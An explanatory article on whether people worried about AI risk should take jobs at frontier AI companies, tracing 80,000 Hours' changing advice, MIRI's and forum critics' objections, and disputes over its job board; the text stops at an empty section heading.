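# Career advice against working at AI labs and its effect on safety researchers' skills

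## Why would someone worried about AI hesitate to take a job building it?

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. A job there can teach the skills that safety research needs, but most of the jobs also help the company build more powerful AI sooner. For example, a software engineer who wants to do safety research might apply to the safety team at a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable AI models. The company might instead offer her a job writing and running the code that trains its next model. The job would pay well and teach her a great deal, but she would be helping to build the technology that worries her.

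Joe Rogero writes in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that engineers ask him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and that he always answers no. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work, instead calls the question complicated in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It has also heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles.

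When 80,000 Hours rewrote that guide in August 2024, it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leading companies. A newer page, *What should you do next?*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples. Older texts call such companies "AI labs" or "AGI labs", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do most of what people can do.

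### Why the choice is hard

The main objection is that the job speeds up the arrival of AI systems much more capable than people, leaving less time to learn how to make sure they do what people want. Researchers call this unsolved problem alignment. How much the acceleration matters depends partly on timelines, estimates of how long it will be until AI can do most of what people can do. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) called it plausible that frontier companies would develop AGI within a decade. If they take the full ten years, a month's acceleration uses up a little under one percent of the time left, and one ordinary engineer would contribute far less than a month.

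An engineer worried about AI can't just learn to make it safe instead of building it, because the two aren't separate trades. *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours' survey of experts on this kind of job, opens with two reasons: some safety work is intertwined with work on capabilities, and many of the ways to learn safety work are jobs that advance capabilities.

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful. Safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A single project can be both, because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its aim.

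Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that may also speed up AI development. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. 80,000 Hours notes that the method has helped people control models but has arguably also sped up the field, because a model that does what people ask is a far more useful product. Rogero finds the same overlap in other safety work. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities can then train the model to score higher on those tests. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, could suggest ways to make the next one more efficient.

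80,000 Hours and Rogero agree that the overlap exists but disagree about its net effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, even when it speeds up the field. Rogero thinks the vast majority of safety work inside the companies enables or excuses further scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) and doesn't address the hard problems. In his view, the engineer should also have turned down the safety job she first applied for.

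She could look for safety work that has less to do with current models. Some researchers use mathematical proofs or formal models to study how future systems might behave, but there are generally fewer jobs of that kind, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. The alternative is empirical research, in which teams run experiments on existing models. These experiments take a lot of programming and machine learning engineering, and many of the people who run them are engineers.

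The standard for those jobs is high. Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test for research engineers, that someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests would probably get an interview. A hiring manager at Anthropic invited applications from people who, given a few weeks, could add a complicated feature to one of the main machine learning libraries or repair a grave fault in it.

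Neither test requires a past job at a frontier company, but a person still has to become skilled enough to pass. 80,000 Hours thinks the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one, probably at a leading AI company. In the same guide, it warns that such jobs may advance capabilities. It also suggests replicating published papers, taking advanced courses and working as an ordinary software engineer. Much of the dispute is about whether these alternatives build the same skills.

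### What the job would give her

80,000 Hours calls the benefit she would take with her career capital: the skills, connections, credentials and character that let a person do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) adds savings, under the name "runway". The reasoning is that some jobs do vastly more good than others, and career capital is one of the main ways to reach them. A young person who neglects it may lose much more impact later than they gain now.

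A shorter definition in 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* leaves out character, which would make the engineer's decision look easier than it is. A job at a frontier company would almost certainly add to her skills, connections, credentials and savings. The effect on her character is less certain, because colleagues and incentives might change what she cares about without giving her a good argument for the change. People in this debate call that value drift.

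Safety research may have lacked frontier-relevant expertise, which is practical knowledge of how the most capable models are trained, tested and deployed. Career capital is also broader than this expertise. A government official with good contacts can have plenty of career capital without it, and an engineer can pass both of the hiring tests above without having seen a large training run go wrong. 80,000 Hours now tells people who work at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", which refers to career capital in general as much as to engineering.

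### Who gives the advice

Much of the advice comes from two overlapping communities. Members of the effective altruism movement try to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, often through their donations or careers, and they argue about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rationalist community grew up around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Rationalists try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions, and many of them have worried about AI for a long time.

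Two Oxford students started 80,000 Hours in 2011, naming it after the length of a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It publishes guides, videos and a podcast, runs a job board, and advises people one to one. It considers itself part of the effective altruism and AI safety communities. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 and has put most of its effort into AI since early 2025.

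By early 2026, 80,000 Hours had given individual advice to more than 7,500 people, and more than 3,000 people had said that it led them to change their career plans significantly. That is a lot of influence for a staff of about fifty. But these changes were self-reported, and the total covers every cause the organisation has worked on, so it doesn't show how many engineers 80,000 Hours steered towards or away from frontier AI companies.

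The biggest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic foundation cofounded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a note to its guide, and a reader with an offer from Anthropic would want to know it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is older and much more pessimistic. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. He had assumed that greater intelligence would come with greater morality, but he soon decided he was wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. For several years from 2013, it worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment.

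In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research that relied heavily on engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders judged that it had largely failed. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment. An organisation with that view is unlikely to recommend a job training models. But according to the same update, MIRI often pointed researchers and engineers to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety work.

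Both communities are divided on this question. In *agrippa's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrippa saw a strong argument for ostracising people who do this kind of work and criticised 80,000 Hours for still advertising ordinary jobs at OpenAI. Someone replied that many people would learn most by doing capabilities work first and then moving to safety.

### Four kinds of job

AI companies employ people in very different jobs. Safety researchers study how to make models do what people intend, what happens inside models, and how models might cause harm. Capabilities researchers look for ways to make models more powerful, for instance through greater scale or better designs. Machine learning engineers write and run the code that trains, tests or serves the models. Non-technical staff work in areas such as sales, hiring, fundraising and public policy.

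80,000 Hours sorts jobs at AI companies by purpose. It puts safety research in a small group of roles that aim directly at reducing catastrophic risk, along with some governance work, the design of policies for releasing models safely, and information security to protect models from theft. It expects the overwhelming majority of other roles, including those in marketing and operations, to speed up the technology, because anything that makes the company more successful helps it build the next model. On this view, non-technical jobs can belong to either group, so someone who writes the rules for when a model is too dangerous to release is classed with the safety researchers, while someone who sells subscriptions to it is not.

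Machine learning engineering also falls on both sides, and it is a harder case because the same craft can serve either purpose. An engineer on a safety team may build the software that tests a model for deception, while another with much the same skills may keep a huge training run from crashing. 80,000 Hours has the impression that, among work outside the safety teams, scaling up models does most to bring transformative AI (AI with effects large enough to remake society) closer, and that work after the main training, such as fine-tuning or building applications, generally does less. The engineer in the opening case has an offer from the training team, where she would probably learn the most about how frontier models are made and would also do the most to speed up their development.

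### The claim that the advice did damage

If advisers talked people worried about AI out of jobs building it, they may have left safety research short of the expertise it needs. That claim depends on four steps, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. Influential advisers discouraged people from taking engineering jobs at frontier AI companies. This fails if most of the advice was permissive, or if the people who objected had few engineers listening to them.
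2. People who would have taken those jobs stayed out. Plenty of people ignore career advice. Others could never have taken the jobs, since the companies have, in Rogero's words, "some of the most competitive hiring pipelines on the planet".
3. Those people failed to gain the same skills elsewhere. Rogero argues that anyone a frontier company would hire for machine learning research is probably good enough already to do high-quality research somewhere else. He may be right about that and the link could still hold, because a competent researcher can lack practical knowledge of how the largest models are trained.
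4. Safety research was worse for it. This fails if something other than engineering skill was holding the field back. 80,000 Hours blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting a job in safety research, and a field that can't supervise the engineers it has may gain little from more of them. Then again, engineers with several years at a frontier company might have become the missing managers.

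80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, so even thirty more experienced engineers would have enlarged the field by a tenth. But proving all four links in the chain would not show that the advice was wrong, because the same engineers would have been speeding up AI while they learned, and that harm could have outweighed the benefit.

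## What has 80,000 Hours advised, and how has it changed?

80,000 Hours at first encouraged engineers. In 2018, guests on its podcast told listeners to build their skills first and worry less about whether the work counted as safety work. In 2023, it reviewed jobs at leading AI companies and was still fairly relaxed about junior roles. In August 2024, it began advising readers to avoid most jobs at these companies by default, but left another guide online that recommends the same companies as places to learn.

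### Skill first

In early 2018, Jan Leike had recently joined the technical safety team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked him when people should switch from mainstream machine learning to safety. Leike said they should switch once they felt confident they had the skills, perhaps late in a PhD. In his experience, people were too eager to get into safety research quickly and not eager enough to build skill. He thought worries about doing capabilities research were "overemphasized" and told people to concentrate on their career capital.

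Leike was talking about research topics, and the training he recommended was usually a PhD, so he wasn't telling anyone to train models for a company. But his reasoning also applies to that case. He saw safety and the rest of machine learning as the same kind of problem, open to the same tools, and on that view skill learned in one would carry over to the other. His team was also trying to hire people who had a machine learning PhD and cared about safety, and it couldn't find enough of them. Someone in that position is more likely to notice that applicants lack training than any harm they did while getting it.

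In November 2018, the podcast featured two engineers who had left PhDs. Daniel Ziegler had left his at Stanford, spent six weeks reading papers and rebuilding their algorithms with a housemate, and become the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Catherine Olsson had gone on to work at OpenAI as a software engineer, then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In *PhD or programming?*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) asked them whether there was much value in someone who cares about safety working on capabilities, with no place on a safety team and little say over what the company releases.

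Ziegler saw some value in people who care about safety taking other roles at a company. He thought the more of them there were the better, and that sympathetic colleagues elsewhere can help a safety team win respect. But he thought working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson said more bluntly that belonging to an organisation and caring about something in the abstract "is not an impact plan". She did accept joining an unrelated project for experience if the mentoring was better there, or working up to a position of influence if the person learned what makes organisations take safe decisions.

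Wiblin had mentioned acceleration in his question, but neither engineer counted it as a drawback. They judged the job by how much good it would do and how much it would teach. Olsson later said it would be harmful for researchers to work only on safety problems, because they would miss ideas and techniques from more established fields. She thought a person who did a PhD in an unrelated part of computer science and then moved to safety would probably do well.

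Olsson also wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a step-by-step guide to go with the episode. She expected readers who knew the basics to need at least 200 hours of focused work to learn to build and debug machine learning algorithms, and told them they didn't need to focus on safety during that time. She suggested that those who couldn't get a safety role straight away could take another role that gave them relevant experience and move to safety later. The options she mentioned included research engineering posts outside safety at AI companies, and one-year fellowships at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft.

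This openly encouraged people to learn in jobs unrelated to safety, but it may not have helped many of them. Olsson warned that ordinary research engineering jobs would probably be more competitive than those on safety teams. If she was right, most people good enough for the ordinary jobs were already good enough for the safety jobs they were meant to lead to.

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note saying that safety teams seemed to need software engineers even more than in 2018, and that applicants needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. In a link at the foot of the page, 80,000 Hours now also warns that working at a leading lab might cause harm. It probably added the link later, since it didn't publish its review of such jobs until June 2023.

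### The 2023 review

Benjamin Hilton wrote that review after 80,000 Hours had surveyed experts and found that they disagreed. 80,000 Hours summed up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thought that for people early in their careers, the biggest effect of the job was probably the skills, connections and credentials they gained, because a beginner was unlikely to have much direct impact, "whether for good or for bad".

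It then judged that many roles that advance capabilities, "especially more junior ones", would not be harmful and might even help. But it also judged that advancing capabilities broadly was "probably harmful", because doing so left less time to deal with the risks.

80,000 Hours gave several reasons why some capabilities work might be harmless or even beneficial. It said the line between capabilities and safety research was extremely fuzzy, and admitted to a somewhat poor record of predicting which research would help safety. It also argued that a lot of work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous, and that more careful companies might keep less careful ones out of the field by moving fast.

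It also raised the possibility of a hardware overhang. If researchers slow down but chip makers don't, the world's computing power keeps growing, and researchers can use all of it at once when they work out how to build very powerful AI. Progress near the end would then be faster, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous.

These reasons would equally excuse a senior researcher on the same project. The only reason specific to junior staff was that they have little effect, which makes the harm small but not zero. If thousands of junior engineers together bring powerful AI closer, each of them is responsible for a small part of that. The case for the job then depends on the person later doing enough good to outweigh that part, which 80,000 Hours did not try to estimate.

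80,000 Hours was also unsure whether such jobs were morally permissible. It guessed that it should sometimes recommend roles that could harmfully advance capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind, which it partly did fourteen months later.

### The 2024 rewrite

The new version, published in August 2024, again gave the recommendation "it's complicated", but its default advice against taking a job now covered most roles at an AI company. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had told readers not to take "certain positions" unless they felt awesome about the company as a force for good. It meant technical work that makes it more efficient to train very large models, and it guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to be harmful as well. The 2024 version kept the same test but advised readers to steer clear of research and engineering aimed at more powerful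 models, and also of product, design, communications, human resources, sales and operations, unless they trusted the leadership and structures enough to feel awesome about them.

Under the 2023 advice, a junior engineer with an offer to build chatbot features could reasonably have thought the job was one of the many junior roles that wouldn't do harm. Under the 2024 advice, she should turn it down unless the company has earned her trust. An engineer with an offer from the team that trains the next model would have found a warning in the advice from either year, at least if her work made training more efficient.

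80,000 Hours also dropped its reassurance about junior capabilities roles. It now considers it "pretty reasonable", as a rule of thumb, to avoid work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to make it safe. It doesn't treat the rule as absolute, and it kept two earlier caveats, one about the hardware overhang and one that an unusually responsible company might do good by moving faster. It added to the second that a reader would first have to believe such a company exists. It also rejected the argument that someone else would do the job anyway.

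80,000 Hours' advice on career capital has changed more subtly. It still thinks that career capital "can be" more important than direct impact at the start of a career, and that for many people a frontier company offers some of the best career capital available for AI safety work. But in a footnote it asks whether someone should take a slightly harmful job now to do more good later. It is wary of the argument for doing so, because people can use it to justify unethical actions, and it generally tells them to try hard to find another way, such as building the same career capital elsewhere. It thinks it would be too dogmatic, though, to say the argument is never right.

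A note is an odd place for this doubt, because whether to accept some harm now for more skill later is the central question for most engineers with such an offer. A reader who skips the notes will read about the benefits of career capital but not the doubt about using them to justify that harm.

80,000 Hours did put some new drawbacks in the main text. An employee may end up with a financial stake that worries a future employer who values independence, such as a government or an outside evaluator. High pay, and extra pay for staying, can keep people in a job after they have decided they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. These drawbacks matter most to people who plan to learn at a company and then leave for safety work elsewhere.

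Several smaller changes point the same way.

| | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the review | Two expert surveys and a "medium-depth" investigation | Three expert surveys and an "in-depth" investigation |
| Roles with high potential to reduce risk | "Many" | "Some" |
| Changing the company from inside | One of the three main advantages | A bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
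| Drawback listed only in this version | The jobs can be extremely hard to get | Money and colleagues may make it harder to think objectively about risks |
| Temperament that suits the job | Pragmatic, comfortable with morally ambiguous decisions | Vigilant, inclined to question the effects of one's own work |
| Leading companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | The same three and Meta |
| Other places to work | PhD programmes, big technology companies, startups | Government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits, university groups, and AI companies that aren't bringing transformative AI closer |

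The last row is about whether people who stayed out of the labs could learn the same things elsewhere. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought some lab roles taught technical skills that "could be much harder to learn elsewhere". In 2024, it wrote that nobody has to work at a frontier company to gain credibility, skills and connections in AI safety, because the field outside had grown so much. It still thinks the companies have better models, more computing power and more information, so it hasn't claimed that outside jobs are equal.

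Arden Koehler, who posted the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that 80,000 Hours had decided on the update in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for these companies. It also wanted to explain why it still made sense for some people to join them.

Most of the events 80,000 Hours then described had happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. He regained control after employees threatened to leave, and during the struggle he seemed willing to take them to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't bind them. Several senior safety staff resigned the following spring. In 2023, 80,000 Hours had found OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all "reasonably inclined towards safety", though it wasn't sure. In 2024 it pointed readers to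 AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on their safety practices, and reported that Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind.

So 80,000 Hours changed its mind about the companies more than about the training they offer, which helps explain the new default. If an ordinary job does good mainly by helping the company succeed, its value depends on whether the company deserves to succeed, and 80,000 Hours had become less confident that it does.

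Before August 2024, 80,000 Hours' published advice on junior capabilities jobs was mostly permissive, so it is a poor explanation for any shortage of experienced engineers that safety teams noticed before then. An engineer who turned down a job because of the rewrite would have missed little more than two years of experience by the end of 2026. However, 80,000 Hours' advisers may have been more discouraging in private than its published advice was.

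### A guide that still recommends the companies

80,000 Hours' separate guide to technical safety research, still online in August 2026, gives different advice. Readers can try some programming, mathematics and deep learning to find out whether they suit the work, but 80,000 Hours writes that the best test for many people is to get a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety.

For details, 80,000 Hours refers readers to a section headed "How to enter", where it advises them to learn the craft on the job, probably at a leading AI company. It names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three places to learn empirical research, and notes in brackets that working at a leading company carries some risk of doing harm. The fuller warning about advancing capabilities comes several paragraphs later. 80,000 Hours adds that people disagree about how harmful this is, and suggests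 that readers look at its other articles and talk to its team.

The advice in the two guides is hard to follow together. In one, 80,000 Hours tells the engineer that the best test of her fit is a job outside safety, and that the best place for such a job is probably a leading AI company. In the other, it tells her to avoid nearly all such jobs unless she trusts the company. She could follow both by finding a company she trusts, or by learning at an AI company that isn't near the frontier, which 80,000 Hours lists as an alternative. But a reader who has seen only "How to enter" might well apply to OpenAI.

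Someone has edited the guide since the 2024 rewrite and left the recommendation in place. The guide refers to the UK AI Security Institute by a name that the institute took only after that rewrite. Other parts of the guide still look old, such as a remark about who was hiring "as of 2023".

### The job board

People also get advice from 80,000 Hours through its job board, where they may see a vacancy without reading any of the arguments. The dispute about the board is mostly over whether a listing means that the job does good, that it teaches something useful, or just that somebody might want to know about it.

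One critic polled effective altruists on Twitter, asking whether they knew that the job board included jobs meant to build career capital, with no way to tell which ones, and whether they thought this was important. Of about 140 voters, 55% hadn't known and thought it was important, and the other answers got about 15% each. The voters were a small, self-selected group answering a question worded by a critic, so the poll doesn't show how many of the board's users misunderstood it. A message at the top of the board already explained that some roles were there for career capital, but most of the voters had either missed it or never looked.

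Staff at 80,000 Hours replied that they couldn't separate jobs with direct impact from jobs for learning, because every role offers some of both. They rewrote their FAQ and planned to mark the organisations they recommended most highly. In September 2023 the critic said the complaint was mostly resolved. At some point 80,000 Hours also added a filter that hides "career development" roles.

The claim that every job is a bit of both works well for a research post on a safety team. It is harder to apply to some of the vacancies listed as examples in Remmelt's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024). In May 2023, Remmelt wrote to 80,000 Hours about jobs on its board, including IT support at OpenAI and a technical product manager at Anthropic who would build prototypes of new products. 80,000 Hours described the board's jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the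 world's most pressing problems. It removed one of the jobs he had flagged, a software engineering role that staff thought had become more focused on capabilities than originally advertised. Nine months later, similar jobs were still listed, and he took the complaint to the Effective Altruism Forum.

Hilton replied under Remmelt's post on 7 February 2024. He said that 80,000 Hours thought working in the labs could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing them. He pointed to his own review for the full argument. His reply is the clearest defence of capabilities jobs as training that anyone at 80,000 Hours gave in these exchanges. Three months later, the organisation decided to revise the review.

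Remmelt's best objection was that 80,000 Hours might not know how many people read the review before they clicked through to apply, and nobody gave him a number. Five days after Hilton's reply, Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours explained that the listings for leading AI companies had linked to the review since the previous summer, but that staff had accidentally deleted the links a few weeks earlier. Nobody at 80,000 Hours had noticed that the warning was missing until a critic complained. Barnes restored the links and also took down an Anthropic vacancy for a "prompt engineer and librarian", which on reflection fell below the bar.

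In July 2024 another forum member called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether, arguing that the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritize serious safety work. The critic accepted that some individuals might do good there, but argued that they would need unusual skill and a clear plan, and that a public job board was a bad way to find them.

The board's manager agreed with much of the criticism and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety first. He had already restricted the board's OpenAI listings to security and direct safety roles, a small share of the company's vacancies. But he kept OpenAI on the board because he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement, and he defended the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless company's models shouldn't leak to its competitors. He said he would reconsider listing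 a safety team's jobs if the team published no relevant research within about a year, or if its stated goal moved away from safety.

He also said the roles he had dropped had seemed "more tangentially safety-related". A critic pointed out that this didn't match what Hilton had said in February, which was that the board listed jobs outside safety because they could be a good career step. The critic seems to be right. 80,000 Hours had stopped recommending ordinary OpenAI jobs as training, and its manager described the change as if it had never quite recommended them. The change was also specific to OpenAI. The same critic counted 33 Anthropic jobs still on the board, though some were presumably in safety.

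Another commenter doubted that the listings did any good. They argued that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world, so anyone capable of valuable safety work there would already know about it, and a listing would mainly add 80,000 Hours' approval. The manager responded by changing the wording of the notices. If the commenter was right, removing a job from the board would also keep few strong engineers out of OpenAI, since they didn't need the board to find it.

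On 20 August 2026, the critic who had run the Twitter poll looked at the board again and added a line to the old complaint, writing that the board was misleading again.

### Since the shift to AI

80,000 Hours turned most of its effort to AI in 2025, but its guide to jobs at AI companies is still the August 2024 text with small edits. For example, the guide now covers OpenAI's 2025 legal fight over nonprofit control and links to an essay by someone who left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic. 80,000 Hours' newer advice for people already at these companies is about using their career capital before it expires.

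The job board has changed to match the new focus. Barnes recommends it to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years and want the best opportunities given that expectation. He says it still includes roles for building career capital.

The 80,000 Hours guide should give more weight to shorter timelines. It still describes powerful AI as something that companies might build "in the next few decades", although in 2025 80,000 Hours said AGI was plausible within a decade. The guide puts career capital first partly because young people have a long time to use it. An engineer who spends three years learning at a frontier company would have 27 left if AGI were thirty years away, but only seven if it were ten. Speeding up AI development also does more harm when timelines are short, because each month lost is a larger share of the time left. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the argument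 for taking a capabilities job as training, unless the skills become useful very quickly.

Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, returned to career advice in 2026 with a rewritten book, *80,000 Hours*, which offers tools for choosing a career in an age of AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) interviewed him about it on 7 May and asked which skills are worth building now. Later that month, he discussed the pros and cons of working at frontier AI companies in *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In July, the host of another podcast, SuperDataScience, told him that the book treats both preparing too long and acting too early as mistakes, but this doesn't settle which one the engineer is about to make.

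Todd's views aren't necessarily those of 80,000 Hours. He told SuperDataScience that he helps the organisation on the side, with strategy and spreading its ideas, but has no ongoing responsibilities there.

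## Who told people to stay out of the AI companies, and why?

While 80,000 Hours was still fairly relaxed about junior roles, others were telling readers of the same forums to stay out of the AI companies. They objected to jobs that make the most capable models more powerful, but disagreed among themselves about safety jobs at those companies. Few objected to learning machine learning itself.

### The argument from MIRI

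The fullest argument came from Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. His colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up part of it from Soares's notes in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022). Soares thought that ideally the whole world would pause work that might bring AGI closer until people understood alignment better. He didn't expect that to happen, but he still wanted individual researchers and companies to stop.

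Soares's reasoning depends on the difference between parallel and serial work. People can divide parallel work among themselves, so ten painters can paint ten rooms in the time one painter needs for one. Serial work consists of steps that must follow one another, so extra people don't speed it up. A commenter on his argument gave the example that nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in one month.

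Soares had already applied this to alignment in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposed that aligning an AGI would take 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel. The other 100 come in four pieces that can be done at the same time but take 25 years each, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers have just enough time. If someone's work brings it two years closer, they run out of time a year before finishing the 25-year pieces, even if that work also completed all 900 person-years of the other research.

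Soares thought that watching how current models behave was mostly parallel work, because many people can do it at once, and that the serial part was theory. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds might take one researcher years of seclusion, or a new generation trained on the half-right concepts of the last one. So he didn't accept the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities. He thought the people who said this were using up scarce calendar time to get a little more of the parallel work done, when that work wasn't holding the field back.

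Bensinger's account adds two more reasons. Soares didn't think current capabilities work was likely to lead to a solution, and he saw no need for more powerful models before looking for a better approach, because researchers already had plenty of models to study and their understanding lagged far behind what those models could do. He wasn't against experiments, and he expected some trial and error with AGI itself to be necessary. He granted that having an AGI tomorrow would teach researchers a lot about alignment, but he thought everyone would die before they could use what they learned.

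Soares argued that each person who chooses not to shorten timelines gives humanity a little more time, even if nobody else does the same, whereas a boycott usually needs many people to have any effect. For people who wouldn't stop doing work that shortens timelines, Soares suggested the less demanding step of keeping their results to themselves.

That step is weaker than it looks because it depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. If the company hires an equally good engineer a week later, the person who declined has barely delayed its work. Soares partly recognised this when he noted that mainstream research is less likely to make a big difference, since someone else would probably have the same idea a few months or years later.

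In the toy model, abstaining also helps only when the time left is close to the time needed. If AGI is ten years away and the longest piece of research takes 25 years, researchers will run out of time whether or not anyone abstains. For someone with short timelines, extra time is valuable only because nobody knows how long the serial work will take. Soares said the real situation was more complex than his model, and that he expected AGI too soon to allow decades of further research.

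One reader objected in a comment on the note that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers can do much more in parallel, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. A defender answered that alignment wasn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, but that a huge number of engineers could help once somebody did. If the defender was right, a shortage of engineers would have done safety research little harm so far, because the field first needed ideas.

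Another commenter argued that some of the serial work needs better models. Features are hard to interpret in small networks trained on handwritten digits, but mostly not in deeper networks trained on large collections of photographs. Parts of interpretability research could therefore hardly have started until models improved. This is the better objection because the commenter accepts that serial work is the bottleneck but denies that capabilities progress only uses up time.

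### Does learning count as capabilities work?

One commenter on Bensinger's post thought that the people most likely to avoid capabilities work because of it were the ones who would benefit from doing some. The commenter argued that nobody gets far in controlling AI with only the vaguest idea of how it will work. They suggested that Yudkowsky spend six months trying to make an AI good at Atari games, and expected this to make him better at alignment and less sure that AGI was close.

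Someone replied that skilling up isn't capabilities work, because capabilities work means advancing the state of the art, which they hadn't done in six months of studying machine learning. The critic answered that, in their experience, people learn by trying to beat existing results and mostly failing, and that a beginner who drops every promising idea for fear of speeding up AI will understand much less. A third commenter suggested reproducing published results, testing how robust they are, trying out new ideas and keeping any important discovery secret.

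An employee doesn't have that option. If an engineer on a company's training team finds a better method, the company will use it even if nobody publishes it. So this exchange is a good defence of learning by experiment at home or at a university, but not in the job the company has offered the engineer in the opening case.

The critic also guessed that if a fifth of capabilities researchers were very concerned about alignment and all of them left, progress would slow by only 5 to 10 percent, partly because about half of progress comes from more computing power. The critic worried that the remaining researchers would be the ones who didn't take the danger seriously, and that they would have no worried colleagues to warn them when AGI came close. This argument assumes that companies listen to worried employees, and one of the best-known people on these forums had already said that they don't.

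### Which jobs to refuse

In April 2022, Becker counted 115 openings for engineers, designers and other technical staff (*There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, 2022). The count covered jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board and jobs at employers on a list of organisations aligned with effective altruism. It included ordinary jobs at OpenAI.

On 30 April, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked readers not to work in capabilities research, especially at companies trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI or DeepMind. "There are few jobs that cause as much harm", he wrote. He had heard only negative things about people in other roles who tried to make those companies safer, and he didn't expect a ground-level engineer to change them much. When someone asked about the safety teams, he exempted DeepMind's. He thought part of OpenAI's team had done harm, but most of its members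 had since left for Anthropic, and he didn't know what the current team was like.

Niel Bowerman, who helped run the 80,000 Hours job board, had commented on the same post a day before Habryka. He wrote that the board listed some capabilities roles for career capital, and that he was keen for people to take them so that they could later help more directly. Anyone who read both comments would have seen 80,000 Hours recommending these jobs as training and Habryka calling them among the most harmful in the world. Habryka's comment got 61 points from readers and Bowerman's got seven. Points are not a reliable measure of what readers thought, but the warning was hard to miss because Becker added a note about each comment to the post.

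Habryka didn't discuss what the jobs teach. A LessWrong thread the same year was started by someone who often talked to developers who didn't want to accidentally speed up dangerous AI but couldn't tell which employers were doing so. One respondent ranked capabilities teams at Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI as worst, followed by pioneering research at a more general company such as Facebook, and then by work on general machine learning software and chips. Earning money for the parent companies ranked far below that, and the respondent thought anyone further down who gave a reasonable share of their income to charity was probably doing more good than harm. The respondent exempted teams doing genuine alignment research from the ranking.

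Another commenter gave much stricter advice, telling people to avoid almost all AI work, as well as work on the compilers, operating systems and hardware that AI needs. The commenter made an exception for anyone who would be put at a significant disadvantage by following this advice, such as a compiler developer with three years' experience. The commenter also didn't think that getting good at capabilities work helped much with alignment, and gave the example of a MIRI researcher whose mathematical work rarely drew on it. That may be true of mathematical theory, but most of the empirical safety jobs that 80,000 Hours describes involve training and testing models.

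One person gave the opposite advice, telling people to work wherever they would get best at machine learning. This person argued that the companies would fill the jobs anyway, and that a small group of very capable people would probably solve alignment. Readers downvoted the answer so heavily that the site hid it. Someone replied that there were plenty of ways to build skills without working at very dangerous companies, but didn't name any.

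Another participant worried that the thread would create a false consensus, because it was easier to call a company bad than to defend it. A moderator then let readers vote separately on whether they agreed with a comment and whether it was worth reading. The worry was reasonable, since a developer who skimmed the thread might have thought that nobody sensible supported learning at these companies, even though 80,000 Hours did. One former member of OpenAI's alignment team did say that the team did good work and that talented people should join it.

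### Mowshowitz on career capital

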